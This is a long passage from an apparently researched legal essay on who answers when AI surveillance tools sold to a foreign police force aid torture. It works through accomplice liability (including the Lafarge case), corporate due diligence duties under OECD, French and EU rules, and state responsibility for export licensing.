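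French law is much clearer on what the executives had to know, because of a case against the cement company Lafarge. Lafarge ran a plant in northern Syria through a local subsidiary and kept it open during the civil war by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. Former employees and two campaign groups, Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), filed a complaint in 2016. The company faced charges that included complicity in crimes against humanity. An appeal court struck out that charge in 2019, and the complainants appealed to France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation.

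Lafarge argued that it had never meant to associate itself with the killings. On 7 September 2021 the Cour de cassation replied that acting "with a view to pursuing a commercial activity" is a matter of motive, not intent (translation from Opinio Juris' *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes*, 2022). An accomplice need only know that others are committing or about to commit the crime and help them do it. The accomplice does not have to belong to the criminal organisation either, according to UNODC's summary, *Cass. crim. 7 septembre 2021*. Verfassungsblog's *Setting It in Stone* (2026) describes the ruling as a clear departure from the ICC's purpose test. The Cour de cassation upheld the complicity charge again in January 2024, according to ECCHR's timeline (2025).

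The only trial so far was on a different charge, financing terrorism, for which the Paris Criminal Court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals on 13 April 2026. According to the court's summary, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026), the payments to three armed groups totalled €5,593,897. The money bought passes for staff and lorries, paid middlemen and went to suppliers the groups controlled. The court found that the defendants knew where the money was going. It also found that they plainly did not share the groups' ideology, but the offence does not require that.

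An AI company might try two of the defences that failed. The executives said the armed groups had extorted the money. The court found no sign of this in the company's emails, and JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports the presiding judge's view that Lafarge had "full decision-making autonomy" and could have closed the plant. The defence also pointed to the influence of the French intelligence services. The court found that France had never asked Lafarge to stay in Syria, and said the argument would have made no legal difference anyway. A supplier that cites its own government's tacit approval is unlikely to persuade a French court.

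The court sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison and fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum. It also ordered Lafarge and four former executives to pay €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. None of this is final, because the company and all eight individuals have appealed, according to AA's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). On 26 May the appeal court released Lafont and the former deputy Christian Herrault under judicial supervision until the new trial, according to Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026).

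The Lafarge verdict is weaker support for accomplice liability than it first appears. Prosecutors can prove terrorist financing without connecting the money to a particular massacre, but they would have to make that connection to prove complicity in crimes against humanity. The investigation into complicity was still open in April. More than 190 former Syrian employees had joined the financing case. ECCHR's *Lafarge convicted of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026) explains that they got nothing because the court held that individuals cannot be victims of terrorist financing.

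### Applying the rules to AI

None of these cases involved an AI model, so the application to AI rests on academic argument. One of Coco's four invented scenarios closely resembles V's tool. An intelligence officer oversees the development of a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows about its biases and potential for misuse but justifies it on national security grounds. The government then uses the flags to round up members of the group. Coco concludes that the officer did not necessarily want the persecution but did help it, so guilt depends on whether the applicable law requires purpose.

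Coco also considers treating the developer as a full perpetrator. This approach applies when people deliberately build a system to commit crimes, as when an engineer disables safeguards as part of a shared plan with the general who orders the strike. It rarely fits a commercial supplier, who may do the work years before the crime and has no common plan with the customer. Negligence is generally not enough for an international crime, so an engineer who tested the system badly would not be guilty.

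The accomplice rules also require a human criminal for the supplier to help. If a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians and no human had the required state of mind, there would be no crime for the supplier to assist, and Coco thinks it makes little sense to prosecute the machine. This limits the rules for some future weapons, but it does not affect the case of state A, whose police knew exactly what they were doing.

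Other lawyers want to fill this gap with command responsibility, the rule that punishes commanders for their subordinates' crimes when they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to suggest targets in Gaza. Scharf and Bazzy argue that human control over such systems is partly an illusion because operators work under time pressure, often cannot see why the software recommends a target, and tend to trust it.

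Under their proposal, the commanders of a digital subordinate would include military officers, procurement officials, operators and the AI's developers. They also propose a category of "digital co-perpetrators", people who would be liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer both ideas to strict liability and think judges could adopt them without a new treaty.

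Command responsibility would appeal to a prosecutor because it has a low threshold. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that the commander only "should have known" about, which is far easier to prove than knowledge, let alone purpose. But the threshold is that low because commanders have exceptional power over their troops, and a developer has no comparable power. The test is effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities. D cannot give orders to state A's police officers or discipline them. Once its model runs on a customer's classified network, the developer may not even be able to see the prompts, as a US court found with Claude.

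Scharf and Bazzy could answer that the subordinate in their theory is the software, not the officer, and that D controls the software better than any general controls a soldier, since D trained it. That is a fair point about design, but most of the doctrine's requirements would still be unmet. A subordinate has to commit a crime, and software cannot form a guilty intent or be punished in a meaningful sense. Coco doubts that AI systems can count as subordinates and cites Alessandra Spadaro, who argues in an article on autonomous weapons that control over a weapon is different in kind from control over people.

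Calling a program a subordinate also raises a problem of fairness to the accused. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. The ban may not strictly cover rules about who is responsible for a crime, but this is the sort of analogy it was meant to prevent. Article 28 also makes civilian superiors harder to convict, because they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Most AI executives are civilians, so much of the advantage of charging them as superiors would disappear.

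The ordinary rule may be useful inside the company, however. If one of V's engineers travelled to state A and knowingly tuned the tool for interrogators, V's chief executive could be responsible as the engineer's superior. The UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly because he had authority over employees who took part in the genocide. Coco also accepts that superiors can be responsible for how their human subordinates use AI.

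### V and D under the two tests

V faces a serious risk of liability under the knowledge test. It built the tool, the police used the ranking to choose whom to detain, and the torture followed, so assistance and substantial effect are not hard to show. The dispute would be over what V's executives knew. Knowing that the police detain dissidents does not amount to knowing that the police torture them, and van Anraat's partial acquittal shows that courts take such distinctions seriously. A prosecutor would look for emails, training visits, support requests and published reports on police custody in state A. If these show that V knew torture was probable and kept the service running, its executives are likely to be guilty under customary law or French law.

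The same evidence might not satisfy the purpose test. V's purpose was to sell software that finds dissidents, and its executives could truthfully say they gained nothing from the torture. The answer would change if the tool did something only a torturer needs, such as predicting which detainees would give up names under pressure. Without such a feature, the ICC prosecutor would have a stronger case under the common-purpose route in Article 25(3)(d), provided the torture was part of the wider attack on civilians that the court's jurisdiction requires.

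National prosecutions do not require such an attack. The UN Convention against Torture requires its members to criminalize complicity in torture, and France is using its torture law against Amesys. American courts face the same choice between knowledge and purpose when victims sue for damages, as Falun Gong practitioners did in *Cisco v. Doe*. V's executives would therefore be much safer in some countries than in others for the same conduct, which is hard to defend in principle.

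The outcome for D depends mainly on timing. When it licensed the model, it knew only that V was a paying software company, and on those facts its executives are not guilty under any test. Suppose that a year later D's executives read in a newspaper what V's customer does with the lists. If D hosts the model, it can now cut V off, and each further month of service is a new act of assistance given with knowledge. A prosecutor would still have to show that a general-purpose model had a substantial effect on the torture, which D would contest. If D had already handed over a copy and gave no further support, its position is much better. Criminal law requires guilty knowledge at the time of the act, and a later failure to act is normally a crime only for someone with a legal duty to act. If V simply downloaded the weights, there may be no later act to prosecute.

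Within each company, the people at risk of liability are those who could have stopped the supply. Drosihn's acquittal suggests that an engineer who knew what the police were doing but had no say over the contract would probably not be liable, unless the engineer personally worked on the tool for the police.

The knowledge test gives companies an awkward incentive not to investigate. D's executives are safest if they never learn who V's customers are, while a more careful company that investigates and then hesitates for six months has created the evidence against itself. Courts can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the truth, but Coco notes that the ICC has generally required a high degree of certainty that the crime will follow. A company that merely never asked falls far short of that standard.

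## The case that companies owe a duty of due diligence

Under the accomplice rules, developer D is safest if nobody at the company asks what vendor V does with the model. Supporters of a duty of due diligence want to remove that advantage by treating the failure to look as a wrong in itself. They argue that a company must search for harm linked to its business, act on what it finds, and answer for harm that a proper search would have uncovered, even if it was not an accomplice.

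The usual justification for this duty is that governments can't or won't protect people from harm caused by companies. Sherman (2020), in *Beyond CSR*, a history of the UN's work on the subject, traces the problem to "governance gaps", in which companies affect people all over the world but societies lack the capacity to manage the damage. In the invented example, the problem is worse than a lack of capacity, because the police of state A, who ought to be protecting people, are torturing them.

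### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the starting point for nearly everything that followed. The Harvard scholar John Ruggie wrote them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the Principles, a company must respect human rights even where the local government does not. A company's "business relationships" include those with state bodies, so V's relationship with the police of state A counts as one.

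What a company must do depends on how it is involved:

- If its own activities cause the harm, it must stop and put things right.
- If it contributes to harm that someone else does, it must stop contributing and repair its share of the damage. It must also use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's behaviour, to reduce whatever harm remains.
- If it did neither, but a business relationship directly links its products, services or operations to the harm, it must still use its leverage. Debevoise and Enodo (2017), a law firm and a consultancy, point out that the Principles do not expect such a company to pay for a remedy.

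A company without enough leverage should try to gain more, for instance by acting together with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would hurt people. The more severe the abuse, the less time the company can wait for improvement. Ruggie (2016) wrote in a letter that ending the relationship "must be an option", particularly where severe abuses continue without progress. He also applies the third category to suppliers "at whatever tier", so D can be linked to the torture even if it never dealt with the police.

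The boundary between contributing to harm and being linked to it matters most for AI companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers, which flags employees who complain about their employer. A customer with a record of illegal union-busting uses it to identify and sack organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm because it was a likely result of the intended use, the product lacked safeguards, and the customer's record increased the risk. If a university obtains the same software for a productivity study but secretly monitors its staff, the seller has not contributed, because nothing about the stated purpose or the customer suggested this would happen.

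V is in a worse position than the seller in the first case, because monitoring productivity at least has an innocent use. D is probably only linked to the torture at first, but a link can become a contribution over time. In another OECD example, a company that keeps buying from an abusive supplier and does nothing about the abuse may end up contributing to it. The same reasoning would apply to D if it learned of the torture and kept serving V.

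The commentary on the Principles warns companies not to assume that due diligence will automatically protect them from legal claims.

### The OECD's six steps

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which applies its older guidelines for multinational companies to AI. The guidance is voluntary. It divides companies into those that supply inputs such as data and chips, those that build, adapt, release or operate AI systems, and those that use them. D and V belong to the second group, as does a developer that distributes open-source models. The users it covers are businesses such as banks and manufacturers, not police forces, so it doesn't apply directly to state A.

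The six steps work as follows:

1. Adopt a policy and put someone in charge of it. Senior managers and the board take responsibility for AI risks in all three groups. Developers and vendors should screen customers before accepting them, and should stay in contact with any reseller between them and the final customer.
2. Look for harm. For developers and vendors, the warning signs include the product (surveillance or predictive policing), the customer (police or intelligence agencies) and the place (conflict zones, or countries with widespread abuses). Foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use. Users should list the AI systems they run and question the suppliers of the risky ones.
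3. Stop the harm or reduce it. Developers and vendors can block certain uses, cap the number of outputs, suspend the system or refuse a customer. After a sale they can withhold support, updates or access to servers. Users can run their own tests and should involve their workers.
4. Check whether the measures worked, which includes reassessing business partners from time to time.
5. Publish the main risks and what the company did about them. Developers and vendors should also report attempts to get round their safeguards.
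6. Help to repair the damage. A company that caused or contributed to it might pay compensation, fund medical care or apologise. A company that is only linked to it should press the business partner to do so.

No developer can investigate every customer of a general-purpose model, and the OECD does not expect it to. The developer should rank risks by severity and likelihood and start with the highest-ranked. It can give every new customer a short questionnaire and send worrying answers to a specialist before anyone approves the sale. The OECD's examples of grave risks include AI that tracks the movements and daily habits of a target group so that someone can act against them. A developer that ranked its risks honestly would therefore put V's tool near the top.

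Under the OECD's guidance, companies need only "consider" declining risky users and staying out of countries where they cannot respect human rights, although the advice to avoid helping to repress peaceful protest is firmer. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for a stronger text, criticises the OECD for not spelling out the risks AI poses to people and the environment.

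Anyone can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government runs. These offices offer mediation, publish a final statement and can make recommendations, but they can't order anyone to pay.

### The French law and the EU directive

France made this kind of due diligence a legal duty in March 2017. Its duty of vigilance law covers French companies whose groups employ at least 5,000 people in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a plan to map the risks of serious harm, check subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, and set up a way to raise the alarm. Unions, campaign groups and others with a legal interest can send a company formal notice and, if it hasn't complied within three months, ask a court to order it to. Victims can claim damages, but they must prove that a better plan would have prevented their injury. The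 Constitutional Council struck out the bill's fines because its wording was too vague to justify punishment.

The law mentions subcontractors and suppliers but not customers. A survivor from state A would therefore have to argue that selling the tool was part of V's own activities. That argument is plausible but less certain than a claim about a supplier's factory.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, was supposed to spread such duties across Europe. The EU delayed it in April 2025 and cut it back in February 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the current wording, and *Omnibus I* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, sets out the main changes.

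| | 2024 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Last resort with an abusive partner | End the relationship | Suspend the relationship |
| Maximum fine | Set by each country, at least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
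| Victims' claims for damages | EU-wide rule on liability | Left to national law |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From 26 July 2029 |

The new thresholds leave out about 70% of the companies that the first version covered. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the Dutch research group SOMO counts 2,907 companies still covered, in 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which have headquarters outside the EU. So the directive could bind a large American developer with enough European sales, but it would hardly ever bind a small software company like V.

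Even a company above the thresholds has limited duties towards the people its customers harm. The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Downstream, that chain includes only business partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company. It excludes what a customer does with the product, as well as the distribution of goods under export control once a government has authorised the export. Business partners also never have to disclose classified information, which a company would often need before selling to an army or intelligence service.

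The directive can arguably be read more widely. It requires companies to deal with harm from their own operations, and the measures it lists include changing "design and distribution practices". Designing a tool to rank dissidents is V's own operation, whoever uses it later. But the lawmakers chose to limit the downstream chain, and a judge might well see a claim about a customer's conduct as an attempt to get around that limit. The European Commission must report by July 2031 on whether the definition of the chain needs changing.

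The most important change for victims is that the EU has deleted the original Article 29(1), which made a company liable if it intentionally or negligently broke its duties to prevent or end harm. The paragraph excluded harm that business partners alone had caused, according to *EP’s First Reading on the Proposal to Amend the Corporate Sustainability Due* (2025) by EAPIL, an association of specialists in cross-border law. If national law makes a company liable for breaking the directive's duties, victims still have a right to full compensation and at least five years to sue, and judges can order the company to hand over evidence.

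*Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, points out that national courts no longer have to apply the directive's standard of care. Under the EU's ordinary rules for cross-border claims, a court generally applies the law of the place where the harm happened, so a claim by a survivor of abuse by state A's police would generally fall under state A's law. A judge can refuse to apply a foreign rule that offends basic principles, but a survivor would much rather not depend on that. Global Witness' *EU CSDDD weakened by omnibus corporate lobbying* warns that leaving liability to each country could fragment the law and leave victims in legal uncertainty.

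The amended directive still lets national parliaments pass stricter rules for specific products or services, which seems to allow a law on surveillance technology. It also lets them narrow older due diligence laws to match the directive, so France could weaken its own law.

### The AI Act's division of duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to parties based on their role in the supply chain. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used by police.

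The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one (roughly what V does), puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider then loses that role for the system, but must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

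Article 53 separately requires the developer of a general-purpose model to tell companies that build on the model what it can do and where it fails. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act defines largely by their effect on the EU.

The deployer, or user, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. (The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available, which is closer to what a provider does.) Public authorities must also assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The duties covering police use were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

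Under this scheme, information flows mostly from the developer to the user, which helps a hospital that needs to know when its software makes mistakes. But D needs to learn from V who the final customer is. Brown argued in 2023 that regulators should require information to flow in both directions.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The EU's reasons are that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that the law of war is a better framework for weapons. Those are respectable reasons, but the law of war doesn't specify what a software company must check before a sale.

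The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends its system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The Act also covers a general-purpose model on the open market, even if a defence ministry has its own version. The exclusion is harder to apply to domestic intelligence services, because their governments can describe the surveillance of protesters as national security. An EU police force that used V's tool openly would probably break the Act's ban on social scoring, which covers systems that rate people on their social behaviour and lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

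### Paperwork or a standard for courts

Critics fear that companies will respond to due diligence duties by producing documents. A company can map its risks, collect signed promises from its partners, pay an auditor and carry on selling. Brown gives an example from the electronics industry. In 2021 Brazilian federal police found that companies had been taking illegally mined gold from Kayapó land since 2015. Some of it may have ended up in phones, tablets and games consoles, although the industry already had supplier codes and audits.

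The first French judgment on the merits points in the same direction. A union complained about undocumented workers at subcontractors of La Poste, the postal company, and in December 2023 a Paris court found the company's risk map too general. The court ordered a better plan but refused to order the particular measures the union wanted. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025. A better plan might lead to better treatment for the workers but doesn't guarantee it.

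Supporters reply that the documents give courts a standard for assessing a company's conduct. In a negligence claim, the court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and there is very little case law on selling AI to foreign police. Courts could use the OECD's warning signs, which governments have already accepted. A company that ignored all three would struggle to show that it had been careful. The EU directive also covers harm that a company "should have" identified, so a company cannot plead ignorance of a problem that a reasonable search would have found.

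Courts have already used these standards in other fields. In a climate case against Shell in 2021, a Dutch court relied on the UN Guiding Principles to interpret the company's general duty of care. In 2024 an appeal court cancelled the resulting order to cut emissions, though it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit them. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), a case about pollution from a Zambian copper mine, the UK Supreme Court held that a parent company can owe a duty to people near a subsidiary's mine if its published materials claim that it supervises the subsidiary, even if it doesn't. A company's published human rights policy can therefore be used against it. However, V's customer is not its subsidiary, so a court would have to extend that reasoning considerably.

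A due diligence standard can do what its supporters claim, but only if someone can enforce it in court. The 2026 amendments removed the EU rule that would have made companies liable for damages when their due diligence failed, so the critics have the stronger argument about the directive, at least until national parliaments fill the gap. They are less convincing about the French law, which keeps that liability. A sensible way to tell real due diligence from paperwork is to ask whether the company has ever lost a sale because of it.

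### What D and V would have to do

V should never have built the tool. All three of the OECD's warning signs are present (a surveillance product, a police customer and a country that tortures detainees), and no safeguard makes ranking dissidents acceptable. Once the tool is in use, V must stop contributing to the torture by ending the service, since complaining to the police is not enough. It must also help compensate the survivors. The rule about weighing the effects of leaving does not justify continuing the service, because the tool makes no detainee in state A safer.

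D should first find out what V sells. If the answer is "software for governments", D should ask more about V's products, its final customers and their countries. D should then write limits into the licence, require V to pass them on to its customers, and keep the right to suspend the service. If V lies convincingly, D may have done everything that due diligence requires even though the torture still happened.

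When the newspaper report appears, D has to act on it. If D hosts the model, it can suspend V's access the same day while it investigates. If V has its own copy, D can refuse updates and support, which will gradually make the tool less useful but won't switch it off. If D published the weights, it had to do nearly all of its due diligence before the release, by testing how easily someone could adapt the model for surveillance and deciding whether to publish it at all.

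The binding laws are poorly suited to this division of labour. V did the most to make the torture easier, but it is probably too small to fall under the French law or the EU directive. D might be big enough, but it is further from the harm, and the directive barely covers what a company's customers do. In practice, a survivor would probably have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the OECD guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

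## The case that the exporting state should answer

The EU's due diligence directive excludes goods whose export a government has authorised, which leaves that government to assess the buyer. Unlike a company, a licensing office can block a sale by every firm in the country, so a careful vendor doesn't lose the contract to a careless domestic competitor. The government can also ask its diplomats and intelligence services about the buyer. Supporters of this position argue that a government with this power and information itself does wrong if it allows a harmful sale.

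In the invented example, state B could have stopped V from selling its tool to the police of state A, and state C could have stopped D from licensing the model to V. Neither government tortured anybody, so a claimant needs a rule against helping with torture or failing to prevent it.

### Article 16: helping another state do wrong

Under Article 16 of the UN articles on state responsibility, a state that "aids or assists another State" in a wrongful act is responsible for that help if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances" and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state did it. The ICJ treated this rule as customary law in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. In *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Moynihan (2016) separates four things a claimant has to show.

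The exporting state must have given actual aid. Weapons, intelligence, airbases and money all count, and so do export credit guarantees, by which a government promises to cover an exporter's losses if the foreign buyer doesn't pay. Political approval normally does not count. On the traditional view, neither does an omission, which weakens any complaint that a government stood by.

The aid must also be connected to the wrong. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that aid need not be essential if it "contributed significantly" to the act. Elsewhere in the commentary it accepted aid that contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan thinks "significantly" should prevail, because the Commission used that word again in its similar 2011 rules for international organisations.

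A state that helps another commit an act is responsible only if the act would also be wrongful for the helper. This requirement keeps a state from being held to treaties it never joined. Torture meets the requirement because every state must refrain from it.

The serious dispute is over whether the assisting state must intend to help the wrongful act or only know about it. The text of Article 16 requires knowledge, but the commentary says the help must be given "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act, which sounds like intent. Supporters of an intent requirement worry that governments, which routinely train, fund and equip imperfect partners, might stop if they had to answer for every abuse they could foresee. Supporters of a knowledge test reply that governments hardly ever want their partners to commit crimes. They want the export earnings or the alliance, so under a strict intent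 requirement the rule would almost never apply. *State Responsibility for Aiding or Assisting International Crimes* (Jørgensen, 2014) cites Annyssa Bellal's argument that there is no basis for holding states to a higher standard than knowledge, which the Sierra Leone court applied to individuals.

A middle position treats practical certainty as a form of intent. A government that is almost certain how its help will be used, and sends it anyway, can't plausibly deny that it meant to facilitate the result. This reading best fits the text and the commentary together, though no international court has adopted it. In the Bosnia case, the ICJ held that an accomplice to genocide must at least know of the killers' intent to destroy the group. The court found that Serbia's knowledge had not been proven, so it did not have to decide whether the law required more.

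On the middle position, the recipient's record matters a great deal. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final years of work on the articles, told a British inquiry into the treatment of detainees that a state could become complicit if it kept cooperating with a partner it knew was committing repeated abuse.

It also matters which officials knew. Under the commentary, the "relevant State organ or agency" that provides the aid must be aware of the circumstances, so an ambassador's report on torture may not count against a government if it never reached the licensing office. A court might well refuse to let a government benefit from its own failure to pass on the report, but the government could rely on the commentary's wording.

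A state responsible under Article 16 answers for its help and not for the torture itself. It owes reparation only to the extent that it caused or contributed to the harm.

### When a company's sale becomes a state's help

Article 16 covers help from one state to another because the UN articles don't deal with companies. V's sale to a foreign police force is therefore not automatically an act of V's government. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary on Article 8 that this is normally true even of state-owned companies. The exceptions are companies that exercise public powers or that the government uses to achieve a particular result.

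So the claimant must find something the government itself did. If B ordered V to make the sale, the sale would be B's act. If B paid for the tool, guaranteed the contract or sent officers to train the police in using it, that would be B's own aid. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar*, the US government's payment for the bulldozers protected their maker, but in a claim against the United States the same payment would count as aid.

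An export licence is harder to classify. The better view is that an official who permits a sale that would otherwise be illegal takes a positive step that makes the supply possible. Nicaragua relies on this in its case against Germany, discussed below. A government can reply that a licence supplies nothing and only lifts a prohibition. If the law requires no licence, however, the claimant can point only to an omission. The perverse result is that, under Article 16, a government that never set up export controls is safer than one that set them up and applied them badly.

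The recipient must also be a state, as it is in the example, since the police are an organ of state A. If V had sold the tool to a militia, the text of Article 16 would not cover the sale, and lawyers disagree about whether a similar customary rule would. Just Security, a US law forum, raised this question about American support for armed groups fighting Islamic State.

### The duty to take care

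The second rule requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't injure other states. A state can break this rule without helping anybody, simply by doing nothing.

The most famous statement of the due diligence duty comes from the ICJ's first case. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and many sailors died. In 1949 the court found Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The court cited every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of other states. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment.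 The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The mere fact that something happened on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew.

The Trail Smelter case is closer to the position of an exporting state, because the polluter was a private company. Fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible, ruling that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

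Neither case fits the example well. The mines hurt British sailors and the fumes hurt American farmers, so in both cases the harm crossed a border against the injured state's will. V's tool entered state A at A's invitation, and its victims are people whom A was torturing at home. Every state has a legal interest in the ban on torture, so torture anywhere violates the rights of all states, but no court has extended the Corfu Channel rule to cover such violations.

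The Bosnia judgment is more promising. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The ICJ held that Serbia had not committed this genocide and was not an accomplice to it, but had broken its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it. That duty starts when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it, and how much it must do depends largely on its influence over the people who might commit the crime. Serbia had a lot of influence over the Bosnian Serbs because it had armed and financed them, but it had not shown that it used any of that influence to prevent the killings.

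A breach of the duty to prevent genocide is far easier for a claimant to prove than complicity. The claimant only has to show that the state should have learned of the risk, not that it knew, and the state's intent is irrelevant. But the court expressly limited its ruling to the Genocide Convention. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) cites the paragraph in which the judges declined to say whether states have any general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. The duty to prevent genocide is also breached only if genocide takes place. And Bosnia received no compensation for the breach, because it couldn't show that Serbian pressure would have saved the victims.

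The UN torture convention also imposes a duty to prevent torture, but only in territory under a state's own jurisdiction. State A plainly violated it, but B and C have no jurisdiction over A's police cells. The European Court of Human Rights held Poland responsible in 2014 for the CIA's mistreatment of two prisoners, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah, but the CIA was holding them in Poland.

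In war, Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions also requires states to "ensure respect" for the conventions, and many lawyers read this as a limit on arms exports to armies that commit war crimes. Moynihan notes that such specific rules typically impose stricter duties on an assisting state than Article 16 does. An exporter of targeting software to an army at war therefore faces more legal risk than B does.

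### Lessons from the climate opinion

The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 set out in unusual detail what due diligence involves. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* describes the main requirements. A state must have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement to regulate the risky activity, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. It must actively look for the scientific information it needs. The more likely and serious the harm, the more it has to do, and for the climate the standard is "stringent". A government with fewer resources still has to do what it can.

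Under the opinion, states must also assess the downstream effects of individual projects, including harm that others cause later. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland took this to mean that a government deciding whether to license an oil field has to consider the burning of the oil, since "fossil fuels are produced in order to be burned". The argument applies easily to V, because a tool that ranks dissidents is made so that somebody can act against those at the top of the list. It applies less easily to D's model, because most of the model's uses are harmless.

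This is an argument by analogy, though. The court was applying a customary duty to protect the environment, which rests on decades of state practice, and no comparable practice exists for software. The opinion does describe how a careful government acts, and if a court ever finds that states owe a duty of care over AI exports, it will probably borrow that description.

### The disagreement over cyberspace

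In 2025 the International Law Commission decided to study due diligence as a separate topic and appointed Penelope Ridings of New Zealand to lead the work. In her first report, in April 2026, she acknowledged that its legal character is unclear. Some lawyers think due diligence is a freestanding obligation, and others think it is only a measure of how well a state has performed some other obligation.

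States have argued about this mostly in connection with hacking. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that no state should knowingly let anyone use information technology on its soil to break international law. In 2021 another group explained that a state also counts as knowing of such an act if another state has notified it in good faith, and that states don't have to monitor everything on their networks.

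By 2023 more than 25 states had described due diligence in cyberspace as binding, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*. They included France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and most of them cited Corfu Channel. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States did not accept that such a rule existed. Sceptics point out that Albania had conceded the Corfu Channel principle in its written pleadings, so nobody argued about it in court. The split matters for AI because several of the leading developers are based in the United States and the United Kingdom.

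### What export laws require

Governments put their responsibility into practice through export control, by reviewing applications and refusing some of them. The rules differ in what they cover and how much risk they allow.

The Arms Trade Treaty is the main international agreement on arms transfers. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and it entered into force in December 2014. Under Article 6, a member state may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Jørgensen notes that the language versions differ on this knowledge requirement, and that the Russian text requires something like certain or reliable knowledge. If Article 6 doesn't forbid the transfer, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms could be used for serious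 violations of human rights or the law of war. The state must refuse if an "overriding" risk remains after it has considered safeguards.

The treaty covers tanks, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and small arms, along with ammunition and parts. V's tool is none of these. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would not.

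EU members have a stricter common standard for military equipment. They must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the goods might be used for internal repression. For other technology, the relevant law is Regulation 2021/821. It lists some surveillance products, such as certain interception equipment, that always need a licence. Article 5 also covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for such an item if its government tells it that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own due diligence must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

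If B were in the EU, whether Article 5 applied would depend largely on the data V's tool analyses. Article 5 probably covers a tool that ranks people by analysing intercepted messages. It might not cover one that only sorts the police's own arrest records, because that involves no covert surveillance, even though the detainees would notice no difference. D's general-purpose model is not "specially designed" for surveillance.

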